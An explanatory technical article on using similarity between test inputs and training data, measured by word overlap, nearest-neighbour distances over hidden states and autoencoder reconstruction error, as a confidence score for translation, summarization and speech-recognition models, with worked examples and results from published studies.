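# Using training-test similarity as a confidence signal for neural sequence-to-sequence models

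## What similarity to the training data can say about an output

A sequence-to-sequence model is a neural network that turns one sequence into another, such as a German sentence into an English one, an article into a summary, or a recording into a transcript. Its output usually reads well even when it is wrong, so the people who deploy it want a confidence score, a measure of how much to trust each result. One way to get this score is to measure training-test similarity, which is how close a new input or output is to the training data. Researchers mostly measure it on the internal vectors the model computes as it processes the input and generates the output.

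Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, describe a failure that a similarity score ought to catch. They fine-tuned the summarization model PEGASUS on XSum, a collection of BBC News articles with very short summaries, and then ran it on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. It often produced the summary "All images are copyrighted". It gave this summary both for an article about a man in Kansas City who fled the police by jumping into a creek and for one about a man in Dorset who found a skull-shaped crisp in a packet. Human raters gave both summaries the lowest mark on a five-point scale. The sentence is grammatical, and the model on the whole gave its CNN and Daily Mail summaries a slightly higher probability than its BBC ones, so neither the text nor the probability indicated a problem.

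The problem also occurs in current speech recognition. Whisper, OpenAI's open speech recognizer from 2022, writes text for recordings in which nobody speaks. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) reports that Whisper produced words or numbers for 40.3% of 301,317 such files. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up about 35% of these outputs, a pattern the paper attributes largely to Whisper's training on video transcripts. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) found words in the output for 61.9% of clips of plain room tone, though it tested only 42 such clips. Zolkepli attributes this to the part of the model that writes the text, which is a language model and produces fluent text even when the audio gives it little to go on. These rates don't establish whether the clips without speech lie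 far from Whisper's training data in its internal vectors, but they do show that a widely used model can still produce stock phrases instead of indicating that there is nothing to transcribe.

### Hidden states and output probabilities

A translation model given the German sentence "Das Haus ist klein." first splits it into five tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The encoder, the half of the network that reads the input, processes the tokens together and computes a hidden state for each one. A hidden state is a vector, or list of numbers. In *Modeling Confidence in Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Niehues and Pham (2019) used vectors of 512 numbers for their German–English system. The vector for "klein" depends on the words around it as well as on "klein" itself.

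The decoder, the half that writes, then produces the English one token at a time. At each step it takes in the encoder's hidden states and the English tokens so far, and computes a hidden state of its own. A last layer turns this state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. With X for the input tokens and Y for the output tokens, the whole computation is

$$E = \mathrm{ENC}(X), \qquad D = \mathrm{DEC}(E, Y), \qquad p_i = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{FF}(d_i))[y_i]$$

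where E and D are the two sets of hidden states, FF is a linear map that gives each vocabulary item a raw score, softmax rescales the scores so that they are positive and sum to one, and the square bracket picks out the entry for the token the model actually wrote.

Suppose the model writes "The house is small." and gives its five tokens the probabilities 0.6, 0.9, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.99 (invented numbers). The output probability of the sentence is their product, about 0.41. Longer sentences get smaller products because they multiply more factors, so people prefer perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. The perplexity of this sentence is 1.20. If "small" had received 0.1 instead of 0.8, the perplexity would be 1.81.

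A model computes encoder states, decoder states and probabilities whenever it translates a sentence, so obtaining them takes no extra computation. Similarity scores use the states, while confidence scores have traditionally used the probabilities, on the reasoning that an uncertain model spreads its probability over several candidates.

### Why resemblance should matter

A model fits its parameters to its training examples, so one should trust it more on inputs similar to those examples. Jindřich Libovický, explaining the work of Niehues and Pham on his blog Machine Translation Weekly in 2019, wrote that the more a sentence resembles the training sentences, the better we can expect its translation to be. Niehues and Pham also point out that human judgements of output quality apply only to the model that produced the output, so training a quality predictor on them would require new judgements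 for every new model. A similarity score needs only the training data, which the developer already has.

The BBC summarizer gives some support for the idea. Ren and colleagues had people rate 100 of its summaries of texts from each of four sources, and counted how many word sequences each source shares with the BBC training articles.

| Test articles | Word-sequence overlap with training data (%) | Average human rating (0.2 to 1) |
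|---|---|---|
| BBC news | 7.3 | 0.698 |
| CNN and Daily Mail news | 6.2 | 0.624 |
| Stories from a Reddit forum | 2.8 | 0.450 |
| Casual chat dialogues | 1.2 | 0.376 |

The ratings fall as the overlap falls. But the table covers only four sources, and a chat dialogue differs from a news article in more than its wording, so the table cannot show that low overlap caused the poor summaries.

### Unfamiliar, wrong, and wrong where

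Similarity to the training data directly measures only how unfamiliar an input is. People who build confidence scores tend to conflate this with whether the output is wrong and which part of it is wrong, but only experiments can show whether similarity predicts either.

A model can still produce good output on text from an unfamiliar source. The average CNN or Daily Mail summary in the table scored not much below the average BBC one, copyright lines included. In the same study, a translation model trained on a standard English–French collection scored higher on legal texts from elsewhere than on held-out text from that collection (0.781 against 0.674 on BLEURT, an automatic quality measure that runs from 0 to 1). The legal texts shared a great deal of vocabulary with the training data.

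Models often produce bad output for inputs that resemble their training data. Niehues and Pham trained a German–English system on TED talks, evaluated it on the same kind of material, and had annotators mark the source words it mistranslated. About 40% of the sentences contained at least one such word.

A score for a whole sentence can at best warn that something is wrong, without showing where. If the model translates "Das Haus ist klein." as "The house is tall.", a proofreader would want "tall" marked, but a user who reads only German would want "klein" marked. Niehues and Pham treat scoring the whole output, each output word and each source word as three separate tasks. They also note that no clear line divides confidence estimation from quality estimation, the broader task of predicting how good an output is without a reference answer.

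Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that distance in a model's internal vectors shows whether an input looks unusual to that model, whereas a detector is supposed to identify inputs from outside the training distribution. They trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The vectors for dogs fell among those for cats, because nothing in the training had required the network to tell the two apart, and a distance score separated dogs from the training classes hardly better than chance. Most of their evidence concerns image classifiers. A translation model has to reproduce the content of its input in detail, so it may well keep more of what distinguishes one input from another, but a small distance still does not prove that an input is ordinary.

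### Ambiguous data and missing data

Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not having learned enough. This distinction explains much of what a similarity score can and cannot do. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is the standard introduction to it.

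The German sentence "Sie haben recht." means "You are right" or "They are right", and without context nobody can tell which. This uncertainty is aleatoric because even a perfect model would split its probability between the two, and more training data would not change that split. According to *JUCAL* (2026), someone who knew the exact distribution of answers for an input would have no epistemic uncertainty about it, even if several answers remained possible. By contrast, a model trained only on TED talks has epistemic uncertainty when translating a wiring manual, because it lacks the examples to find the right translation, even if there is only one.

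A common formalization imagines many versions of the model, each with parameters Θ that fit the training data about equally well:

$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_\Theta[p(y \mid x,\Theta)]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\Theta\big[H(p(y \mid x,\Theta))\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(Y;\Theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, and I is mutual information, which here measures how much the versions' predictions differ. If two versions each give "you" and "they" a probability of 50%, the total uncertainty is log 2, and all of it is aleatoric. If one version gives "you" 100% and the other gives "they" 100%, the average is still 50–50 and the total is still log 2, but all of it is epistemic.

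*Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) contrasts this definition with that of other researchers, who count how many candidate models remain. Under their definition, the two disagreeing versions represent almost no epistemic uncertainty, because the data have ruled out everything else. Training-test similarity fits another definition, based on how well the training data support a prediction.

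Li and colleagues observe that disagreement between versions shrinks as training data of the same kind accumulate. Training the BBC summarizer on ten times as many BBC articles would make its versions agree more, perhaps on CNN articles too, but CNN articles would still differ from the training data. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves the general point with a constructed example in which no amount of data from the usual source removes the uncertainty, but a single observation obtained another way removes all of it. The textbook claim that more data reduce epistemic uncertainty therefore holds only when the data are of the right kind.

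Similarity can only indicate missing data, because it measures how far a new sentence lies from the training sentences, regardless of how ambiguous their translations were. "Sie haben recht." can mean "You are right" or "They are right", but it probably sits in the middle of any German training set, so a distance score would not flag it. Niehues and Pham acknowledge that their similarity method ignores that some outputs are inherently harder to predict than others. Ren and colleagues accordingly use both measures, treating output probability as the estimate of ambiguity and distance as the estimate of missing data. This division is rough, since a model that has seen too few examples may also spread its probability across many outputs.

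### AUROC and Kendall's tau

The experiments repeatedly use two numbers to evaluate a score, one for how well it detects unfamiliar inputs and one for how well it predicts output quality. Five invented articles, all summarized by the BBC model, can illustrate both.

| Article | Source | Distance from training data | Summary quality (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | BBC | 1 | 80 |
| B | BBC | 2 | 50 |
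| C | BBC | 4 | 60 |
| D | CNN | 3 | 70 |
| E | CNN | 5 | 20 |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random out-of-distribution input (from a different source than the training data) gets a higher distance than a random in-domain input (from the same source). Pairing each CNN article with each BBC article gives six pairs. E lies farther out than all three BBC articles, and D lies farther out than A and B but not C, so the distance ranks five of the six pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than chance, and below 0.5 in-domain inputs tend to get the higher distances. AUROC is useful for comparing methods because computing it doesn't require a cut-off, but for the same reason an operator can't use it to decide where to put one.

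Kendall's tau ignores the source and compares distance with quality. It takes every pair of articles, ten in all, and asks whether the nearer one has the better summary. The answer is yes for eight pairs and no for two (B with C, and B with D). Tau is the difference divided by the number of pairs:

$$\tau = \frac{8 - 2}{10} = 0.6$$

It runs from −1, where the order is exactly backwards, through 0, where there is no relation, to 1.

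The pair B and D counts as a success for AUROC, because the CNN article is the more distant one, but as a failure for tau, because the CNN article got the better summary. The pair C and D counts as a failure for AUROC and a success for tau. A method can therefore do well on one measure and badly on the other, so a paper that reports only AUROC has not shown that its score predicts quality.

Ren and colleagues report both, and their taus fit the account of missing data given above. Across all 400 rated summaries, a distance score computed on the encoder states had a tau of 0.336 with the human ratings. Ignoring ties, this means the score put about two in three pairs in the right order. Among the 100 BBC summaries alone, tau was 0.015, effectively zero. The score could distinguish the sources, which differed in quality, but it did not indicate which of two BBC articles the model had summarized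 better.

### What people do with the score

The oldest use of confidence scores is deciding where to direct human effort. A translation agency with limited editing hours can send the lowest-confidence sentences to its post-editors (people who correct machine output). Niehues and Pham tested the same idea on transcripts of telephone speech. With a score that combined similarity and output probability, checking the 20% of words with the lowest confidence found about 60% of the errors, compared with about 20% for a random selection of the same size. Most of the gain came from output probability, since checking words by probability alone found 55% with the same 24-layer model. These figures are from 2019, and the models were far smaller than today's.

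A score on the source words also lets the system ask the user to rephrase. Someone who writes German and cannot read English cannot correct the translation, but can replace an awkward German word if the interface marks it.

The remaining use is to withhold the output. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, suggest telling the user that the system cannot produce an output for this input. Ren and colleagues mention hiding the generated text or switching the feature off. They distinguish refusing every unfamiliar input from selective generation, in which the system shows an output only when its predicted quality is high enough. Refusing every unfamiliar input would throw away many acceptable CNN summaries along with the copyright lines.

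### The steps in order

Putting a similarity score to work involves six decisions, and each one limits the next.

1. Choose the states. Encoder states describe the input and are available before the model has written anything. Decoder states also reflect the output.
2. Measure the distance between the new states and those from training, either once for the sentence as a whole or separately for each token.
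3. Compress the reference data. Storing a vector for every training token soon becomes impractical, so a small network trained to reproduce typical states (an autoencoder) or a fitted statistical distribution takes their place.
4. Combine the distance with the output probability, so that the score reflects ambiguity as well as missing data.
5. Set a threshold, in the knowledge that a strict one will also reject some in-domain inputs.
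6. Check the score against quality, using human ratings or reference outputs from the sources the system will meet in use, and look at each source separately as well as at the pool.

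## Comparing an input with stored training examples

The simplest similarity measures compare the words of a new sentence with the words of the training sentences, and don't need hidden states at all. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Glass-Box Features*, tested two of them as predictors of translation quality. One is n-gram coverage, the share of a sentence's n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) that also occur somewhere in the training data:

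$$\mathrm{coverage}_n(x) = \frac{\text{number of n-grams of } x \text{ found in the training data}}{T - n + 1}$$

T is the number of tokens in the sentence, so the denominator is the number of n-grams in the sentence. Suppose the training data consist of "Das Haus ist groß." and "Der Hund ist klein." The new sentence "Das Haus ist klein." has full coverage for single tokens and pairs. One of its three triples, "Haus ist klein", does not appear in the training data, so its coverage for n = 3 is two thirds.

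The other measure uses edit distance, the number of tokens one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one sentence into another. Wang and colleagues find the 1 to 30 training sentences with the smallest edit distance to the input and average their similarity to it. They do the same for the output.

They then compared these measures with human quality ratings in six language pairs, using the Pearson correlation, which ranges from 0 for no linear relation to 1 or −1 for a perfect one. Coverage of single tokens had a correlation of 0.46 with quality for Romanian–English and 0.42 for Estonian–English, but only 0.08 for English–German and 0.13 for English–Chinese, the two pairs with the most training data. Almost every word occurs somewhere in a very large training set, so coverage probably varies little from one input to another. The average log probability of the output tokens correlated more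 strongly with quality in all six pairs. Wang and colleagues note that coverage was common in quality estimation for older statistical translation systems, but they consider it too weak for neural ones.

Both measures were more useful when added to a quality estimator trained on human ratings. Adding coverage raised the estimator's correlation from 0.637 to 0.665 for Sinhala–English, and also raised it for the other three pairs with little or moderate training data. It slightly lowered the correlation for English–German and English–Chinese, but adding the edit-distance neighbours helped for both of those pairs.

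Neither measure accounts for meaning. "Die Bank ist geschlossen." (the bank is closed) and "Die Bank ist gestrichen." (the bench is painted) differ in a single token, but "Bank" needs a different translation in each. "Das Häuschen ist winzig." (the little house is tiny) shares no noun or adjective with "Das Haus ist klein." (the house is small), but a model that translates one correctly may well translate the other correctly too.

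### Ordinary sentences often have no close match

Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Scalable Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation*, measured how close test sentences usually come to the training data. They took 3,003 news sentence pairs from WMT'14, a standard translation benchmark with 4.5 million training pairs. For each test sentence they retrieved training sentences with many words in common and kept the highest value of

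$$\mathrm{sim}(x, x') = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{dist}(x, x')}{\max(|x|, |x'|)}$$

where dist is the edit distance and the bars denote length. "Das Haus ist klein." and "Das Haus ist groß." differ in one of five tokens, which gives 0.8.

Dai and colleagues report that nearly 75% of test sentences had a similarity below 0.4, though the counts they list give 79% for the German sentences and 76% for the English ones. Only 5 of the 3,003 sentences in either language reached 0.8. The models still translated this test set about as well as expected of a standard model, with BLEU scores of 31.4 into English and 27.2 into German. BLEU is an automatic measure of overlap with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. These scores are averages over the whole set, so they don't show how well the models translated the least similar sentences, but sentences below 0.4 make up most of the set.

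Legal sentences tend to have closer matches than news sentences because legal texts repeat fixed formulas. In JRC-Acquis, a collection of European Union law, about 35% of the English test sentences had a match of 0.8 or more. Rejecting everything below 0.4 would discard 29% of these sentences but 76% of the English news sentences. A low similarity score is therefore informative only when compared with the scores of ordinary in-domain text.

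### Nearest neighbours among hidden states

Comparing hidden states, unlike comparing words, can separate the two senses of "Bank" because hidden states depend on context. *How to know when machine learning does not know*, by Papernot and Frosst, describes a forerunner of this approach from image classification, called Deep k-Nearest Neighbors. The method runs an image through a trained network and finds, at every layer, the k training images with the most similar internal vectors. It then counts how many of these neighbours have a different label from the one predicted. The prediction's credibility is the share of held-out calibration images for which this count is higher. When Papernot and Frosst showed pictures of printed letters to a network trained on handwritten digits, the network's output probabilities were medium to high for many of them, but the credibility was low for all.

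A translated sentence has no single label to count, so Niehues and Pham use the distance itself as the score. They run the encoder over the source side of the training data once and store the top-layer hidden states. A new sentence goes through the same encoder, and a search finds the stored vectors closest to its own. They tried this in two ways. For the sentence as a whole, they average the hidden states of its tokens and measure the distance to the nearest training average:

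$$s = \min_{k \in \text{train}} \left\lVert \frac{1}{I_k}\sum_{j=1}^{I_k} e_j^k \;-\; \frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I} e_i \right\rVert_2$$

For a single token, they measure the distance to the nearest hidden state of any token in any training sentence:

$$s_i = \min_{k \in \text{train},\; 1 \le j \le I_k} \left\lVert e_j^k - e_i \right\rVert_2$$

In both formulas, e with a superscript k is a hidden state from training sentence k, which has I<sub>k</sub> tokens, and e without a superscript is a hidden state from the new sentence, which has I tokens. The double bars stand for Euclidean distance.

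The sentence-level and token-level distances can disagree. For example, suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, and the training set is one sentence whose two tokens have the states (1, 0) and (3, 0). A new sentence with the states (2, 3) and (2, −3) has the same average, (2, 0), so its sentence distance is zero, but each of its tokens is about 3.2 away from the nearest training token. In the German–English experiment, both distances detected faulty translations nearly as well as output probability did.

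An exact search would compare every new vector with every stored one, which is slow for millions of vectors. Niehues and Pham therefore used Annoy, a library for approximate search. *Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation* (Khandelwal, Fan and colleagues, 2020) describes how a similar library, FAISS, speeds up the search. FAISS first groups the stored vectors into clusters, about 131,000 in the paper's largest experiments. At test time it searches only the clusters whose centres are closest to the new vector, 32 in this case. If the true nearest neighbour is in a skipped cluster, the reported distance is somewhat too large.

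### What it costs to store the training data

A hidden state of 512 numbers at 4 bytes each takes up 2,048 bytes. The TED talks that Dinh, Palzer and Niehues (2024), in *Quality Estimation with k-nearest Neighbors and Automatic Evaluation for Model-specific Quality Estimation*, used for training contain 174,443 sentences. A sample of 100 translated TED sentences that they annotated by hand had 2,110 tokens, or about 21 per sentence. Storing one vector per token then requires

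$$174{,}443 \times 21 \times 512 \times 4 \text{ bytes} \approx 7.5 \text{ GB}$$

The same calculation for a corpus of 40 million sentences, assuming the same sentence length, gives 1.7 TB.

| What is stored | TED talks (174,443 sentences) | 40 million sentences |
|---|---|---|
| One vector per token | 7.5 GB | 1.7 TB |
| One averaged vector per sentence | 0.36 GB | 82 GB |
| One vector per token, compressed to 64 bytes | 0.23 GB | 54 GB |

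Measured sizes are of the same order. Dai and colleagues needed 37 GB for 467,000 pairs of legal sentences, which take up less than 100 MB as plain text, and 145 GB for the WMT'14 German–English data. The last row of the table uses the compression that Khandelwal and colleagues applied to their vectors. This compression makes even the larger corpus manageable, but the compressed vectors only approximate the originals, and because the score is a distance, any error in the vectors directly affects it.

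Search time grows as well. Khandelwal and colleagues found that looking up 64 neighbours per token among billions of stored vectors made translation about a hundred times slower.

### Nearest neighbours of the output tokens

One can judge the output rather than the input by storing decoder states, each with the target token that followed it in the training data. Khandelwal and colleagues built such a datastore to improve translations. At each step, their system retrieves the nearest stored states, turns their tokens into a probability distribution that gives closer neighbours more weight, and mixes it with the model's own distribution. For a strong German–English model, a datastore of 770 million tokens from the model's own training data raised BLEU from 37.59 to 39.08 without further training. This supports the assumption that nearby decoder states tend to be followed by the same next word.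 However, Dai and colleagues saw practically no change on WMT'14, which they attribute largely to the low similarity between its test and training sentences.

Dinh and colleagues' method, kNN-QE, uses the neighbours to judge a translation rather than to change it. They build the datastore by feeding the model each training sentence with its human translation, so every stored decoder state follows the opening words of a correct translation. When the model translates a new sentence, its decoder states follow the words it has already produced. If those words are good, the states should be more similar to the stored ones.

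For each output token the method retrieves the k nearest stored tokens and derives four scores:

- the average Euclidean distance to these neighbours;
- the average similarity between the whole output sentence and the training sentences that contain the neighbours, which a separate sentence-embedding model computes;
- the number of different tokens among the neighbours, where a high number suggests that the model is unsure;
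- the number of neighbours identical to the token the model wrote.

The last two scores resemble the label counts in Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, with the target token as the label. A sentence's score is the average of its token scores. The first two scores worked best with a single neighbour, while the last two improved with more, and Dinh and colleagues used ten.

Methods like kNN-QE are difficult to evaluate because public test sets contain human ratings of other models' translations, whereas kNN-QE scores the output of its own model. Dinh and colleagues therefore used MetricX-23, an automatic metric that compares a translation with a human reference, in place of human ratings. They computed the Spearman correlation between the MetricX-23 and kNN-QE scores. Spearman correlation and Kendall's tau are both rank correlations, but Spearman usually gives larger values on the same data.

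They tested two English–German models: one trained from scratch on TED talks, and DeltaLM, which was pretrained on much other text and then fine-tuned on TED talks. The test sentences came from TED talks and from WMT22, a mix of news, conversation, e-commerce and social media.

| Score | From scratch, TED | From scratch, WMT22 | DeltaLM, TED | DeltaLM, WMT22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output probability | 0.535 | 0.525 | 0.462 | 0.423 |
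| Token distance | 0.650 | 0.623 | 0.575 | 0.438 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.570 | 0.553 | 0.527 | 0.398 |
| Number of different tokens | 0.475 | 0.469 | 0.423 | 0.336 |
| Neighbours matching the output | 0.489 | 0.497 | 0.410 | 0.348 |
| All four combined | 0.652 | 0.627 | 0.576 | 0.439 |
| Token distance, 20% of the datastore | 0.620 | 0.601 | 0.554 | 0.412 |
| Token distance, Europarl datastore | 0.546 | 0.514 | 0.543 | 0.414 |
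| Supervised quality estimation | 0.773 | 0.793 | 0.705 | 0.771 |

Token distance beats output probability by about 0.1 in three of the four columns. In the fourth, DeltaLM on WMT22, the two are nearly level. Dinh and colleagues suggest that DeltaLM learned from such text in its earlier training, which the TED datastore does not cover. The same problem would arise for any pretrained model whose original training data are unavailable. Combining token distance with the other scores adds almost nothing.

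COMET-Kiwi, a supervised quality estimation model trained on human ratings, performs much better than the other methods in every comparison. Its lead may be somewhat inflated because MetricX-23 was also trained on human ratings.

The Europarl row shows how much of the signal depends on storing the model's own training data. Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings, was not in the training data of the model trained from scratch. A Europarl datastore about as large as the TED one still gave correlations close to those of output probability. Dinh and colleagues think this is because the stored states come from good human translations, so closeness to them indicates quality whether or not the model was trained on them. But a datastore built from a fifth of the real training data did better than the whole Europarl datastore. With this smaller datastore and one neighbour per token,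 translation took about 19% longer.

These figures measure agreement with MetricX-23, although Dinh and colleagues at times describe them as correlations with human judgement. To check whether the metric can replace human ratings, they used it to rank ten quality-estimation systems and compared that ranking with the one from human ratings. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.939 across 14 translation systems and four kinds of text, but only 0.261 on news translations from a single system. In another check, neural metrics of this type still produced good rankings with one system as long as the text was varied, which makes the WMT22 columns more trustworthy than the TED ones.

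In a small test, the team also labeled each of the 2,110 TED tokens and 3,503 tokens of translated news as good or bad. For the model trained from scratch, token distance again did better than output probability. Its Pearson correlation with the labels was 0.21 on both sets, while that of output probability was 0.07 on TED and 0.14 on news. A correlation of 0.21 is still too weak to settle whether any single word is wrong.

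### When to keep the data

Storing the hidden states is practical for a model trained on a few hundred thousand sentences, since 7.5 GB fits on an ordinary disk and a fifth of that gives nearly the same result. With a larger corpus, one could store only the text and compute hidden states on demand, as Dai and colleagues do to improve translations. For each input, they find up to 16 training sentences with similar wording, run the model on those alone, and build a datastore of at most about 1.3 MB. When using two training sentences per input, their system ran at almost 90% of the plain model's speed. They did not test the distances as a confidence score, and a search by wording would miss training sentences that express the same meaning in different words.

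The stored examples also help people understand a score. In one case from Khandelwal and colleagues, all the retrieved neighbours had "military" as the next word. They came from sentences about authority or control over the military in different countries and centuries, so a reviewer could see what they had in common with the new sentence. In Papernot and Frosst's example, a doctor can look at the patient records nearest to a new case instead of blindly trusting or dismissing a diagnosis. The neighbours show which examples the model represents similarly, but this does not prove that those examples caused the output. They can still help developers decide how to fix an error. If a wrong prediction is close to mislabelled training examples, developers can remove these and retrain the model. If it has no close neighbours, they know what kind of data to collect.

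## Replacing the stored examples with an autoencoder

Niehues and Pham avoid storing every hidden state by training an autoencoder on the states from the training data. An autoencoder is a small network that learns to reproduce its input. It reproduces familiar kinds of states more accurately than unusual ones, so its error can replace the distance to the nearest training example.

Machine Translation Weekly explains why this should work. The autoencoder passes each state through a bottleneck, a middle layer too narrow to memorize everything. Training minimizes the average reconstruction error over all tokens, so common kinds of states have the most influence on what the network learns to preserve. The error therefore depends on how common a kind of state is, as well as how far it lies from the training data. A rare surname might get a large error even when the model copies it correctly.

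### The procedure

1. Train the translation model as usual and freeze its parameters.
2. Run it over the training data and collect the top-layer hidden state of every token. Encoder states require only the source sentences, while decoder states also require their translations.
3. Train an autoencoder with one hidden layer to reproduce these states, one token at a time.
4. For a new sentence, measure the Euclidean (L2) distance between each token's state and its reconstruction.
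5. Use the lowest token confidence, which means the largest error, as the score of the whole sentence.

In symbols, the autoencoder and the token score are

$$\mathrm{Auto}(e) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 e + b_1) + b_2, \qquad s_i = \lVert e_i - \mathrm{Auto}(e_i) \rVert_2$$

The autoencoder learns the matrices W and the vectors b, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the five tokens of "Das Haus ist klein." have errors of 1.1, 1.4, 0.9, 3.2 and 0.8 (invented numbers), the sentence gets a score of 3.2, the largest error, which is the one for "klein".

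Using the largest token error as the score suits the task, since a single mistranslated word makes a sentence faulty, but it also gives long sentences higher scores. If each token independently has a 2% chance of an error above some limit, a 10-token sentence exceeds the limit 18% of the time and a 40-token sentence 55% of the time. Long sentences also contain more translation mistakes, so part of the score's success may reflect length.

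For states of 512 numbers and a bottleneck of 256 units, the autoencoder has

$$\underbrace{512 \times 256 + 256}_{\text{into the bottleneck}} + \underbrace{256 \times 512 + 512}_{\text{out of it}} = 262{,}912$$

parameters. At 4 bytes each they take up about 1.05 MB, roughly a seven-thousandth of the 7.5 GB needed to store all the token states of the TED talks. The size stays the same for a corpus of 40 million sentences. One can also train the autoencoder on each batch of states as the model computes it, so the full set never has to be on disk.

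### A two-dimensional example

A small example, adapted from *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025), shows when the reconstruction error agrees with the distance to the training data and when it does not. Suppose each state has two numbers, and the training states are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), which all lie on the diagonal. An autoencoder without the sigmoid can reproduce them with only one bottleneck unit. The unit holds the average of the two numbers, and the output layer copies that average to both outputs.

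| Test state | Reconstruction | Reconstruction error | Distance to nearest training state |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.5, 2.5) | (2.5, 2.5) | 0 | 0.71 |
| (1, 3) | (2, 2) | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| (100, 100) | (100, 100) | 0 | 137 |

The autoencoder detects that (1, 3) lies off the diagonal, but it reproduces (100, 100) perfectly even though this state is far from anything in the training data. It has learned the direction in which the training states vary, but not their range along it.

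The sigmoid limits the problem because the bottleneck value can't go above 1. Let m be the average of the two numbers, and let the autoencoder write the following value twice:

$$2 + \frac{4}{w}\left(\sigma\big(w(m-2)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

With w = 1, the output never exceeds 4, so (100, 100) gets an error of 136. With w = 0.1, the output can reach 22, and (10, 10) gets an error of only 0.57. That is less than half the error of (1, 3), even though (10, 10) is seven times as far from the nearest training state. The smaller w also fits the training data better, reducing the error for (3, 3) from 0.11 to 0.001. Training for low reconstruction error therefore favours the version that is worse at detecting distant states.

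States as extreme as (100, 100) are unlikely in practice because standard Transformers, which Niehues and Pham used, normalize their top-layer states, and this keeps the vectors similar in length. Unfamiliar combinations of familiar features are a more realistic concern.

### The German–English experiment

Niehues and Pham's German–English system was a 12-layer Transformer that scored 30.6 BLEU on the TED test data. Of the 1,177 sentence pairs annotated for mistranslated source words, 470 (39.93%) contained at least one.

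They then ranked the sentences by confidence and counted how many of the 470 faulty ones were in the lowest 10% (118 sentences) and the lowest 20% (235 sentences). Even a perfect ranking could find only 25% of the faulty sentences in the lowest 10%, and 50% in the lowest 20%. The table converts their percentages into sentence counts and adds the results expected from random and perfect rankings.

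| Score | Faulty sentences found at 10% review | Faulty sentences found at 20% review |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 47 | 94 |
| BEER (uses a reference translation) | 49 | 116 |
| Output probability | 83 | 156 |
| Nearest neighbour, sentence average | 80 | 150 |
| Nearest neighbour, single tokens | 79 | 154 |
| Encoder autoencoder, 128 units | 64 | 121 |
| Encoder autoencoder, 256 units | 68 | 139 |
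| Encoder autoencoder, 512 units | 64 | 121 |
| Decoder autoencoder, 128 units | 71 | 141 |
| Decoder autoencoder, 256 units | 76 | 150 |
| Decoder autoencoder, 512 units | 71 | 147 |
| Perfect ranking | 118 | 235 |

Of the 118 sentences a post-editor checks, 70% need correction if output probability selects them, 64% with the best decoder autoencoder and 58% with the best encoder autoencoder, compared with 40% in a random selection. The autoencoders are useful, but on this task none of them beats output probability, which the model computes anyway.

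BEER is an automatic metric that compares the translation with a human reference. Even with access to the reference, it found only two more faulty sentences than expected by chance at 10% review, though it did better at 20%. This is probably because a correct translation can differ from the reference in many words, while a faulty one can differ in only one.

For encoder states, compression reduced the number of faulty sentences found, from 79 and 154 when searching all the stored token states to 68 and 139 with the best autoencoder. Niehues and Pham did not run a nearest-neighbour search on decoder states, so the same comparison cannot be made for the decoder autoencoder.

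### How much the gaps mean

Niehues and Pham give no significance tests for these results, but the counts allow a rough check. The number of faulty sentences in a random selection of 118 has a standard deviation of about 5. The weakest autoencoders found 64, more than three standard deviations above the expected 47, so chance is unlikely to explain their success.

Comparing two scores is harder because their lists overlap, and the difference comes only from sentences that are on just one list. Suppose two lists of 118 share half their sentences, and about two thirds of the rest are faulty. The difference between the two counts of faulty sentences then has a standard deviation of about 5, so the gap of 7 between output probability and the best decoder autoencoder could easily be chance, but the gap of 15 between output probability and the best encoder autoencoder probably isn't. If the lists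 shared nearly all their sentences, a gap of 7 would be much stronger evidence. Anyone repeating the experiment should therefore resample the sentences, keeping the rankings fixed, to see how often the order of the two scores changes.

Such a test would cover only the choice of sentences. The order could also change with a different language pair, a different type of text, or an autoencoder retrained from another random starting point.

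### Encoder or decoder states

The decoder autoencoder found more faulty sentences than the encoder autoencoder at every bottleneck size and both review levels. Niehues and Pham consider this reasonable because decoder states contain more information about the output. An encoder state can look ordinary even when the decoder picks the wrong meaning of a word. All six comparisons use the same 1,177 sentences, so they are not independent.

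A system that rejects inputs before translating them still has to use encoder states. Encoder states also make it possible to mark difficult source words directly, because each state corresponds to one source token.

Decoder states may be less useful for detecting stock phrases that nobody said, such as "thanks for watching", which probably occurs many times in Whisper's training transcripts. If the decoder states for such a phrase resemble those from training, an autoencoder will reproduce them closely even when the recording contains no speech. Niehues and Pham did not test this case, since their speech experiments used telephone conversations.

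### The size of the bottleneck

A bottleneck of 256 units, half the size of the states, gave the best results for both encoder and decoder. With 512 units, the encoder autoencoder still found exactly as many faulty sentences as with 128, and the decoder autoencoder came close to the best result. This is surprising because a network with as many bottleneck units as inputs could learn to copy everything, and its error would then be close to zero for all sentences and useless as a signal.

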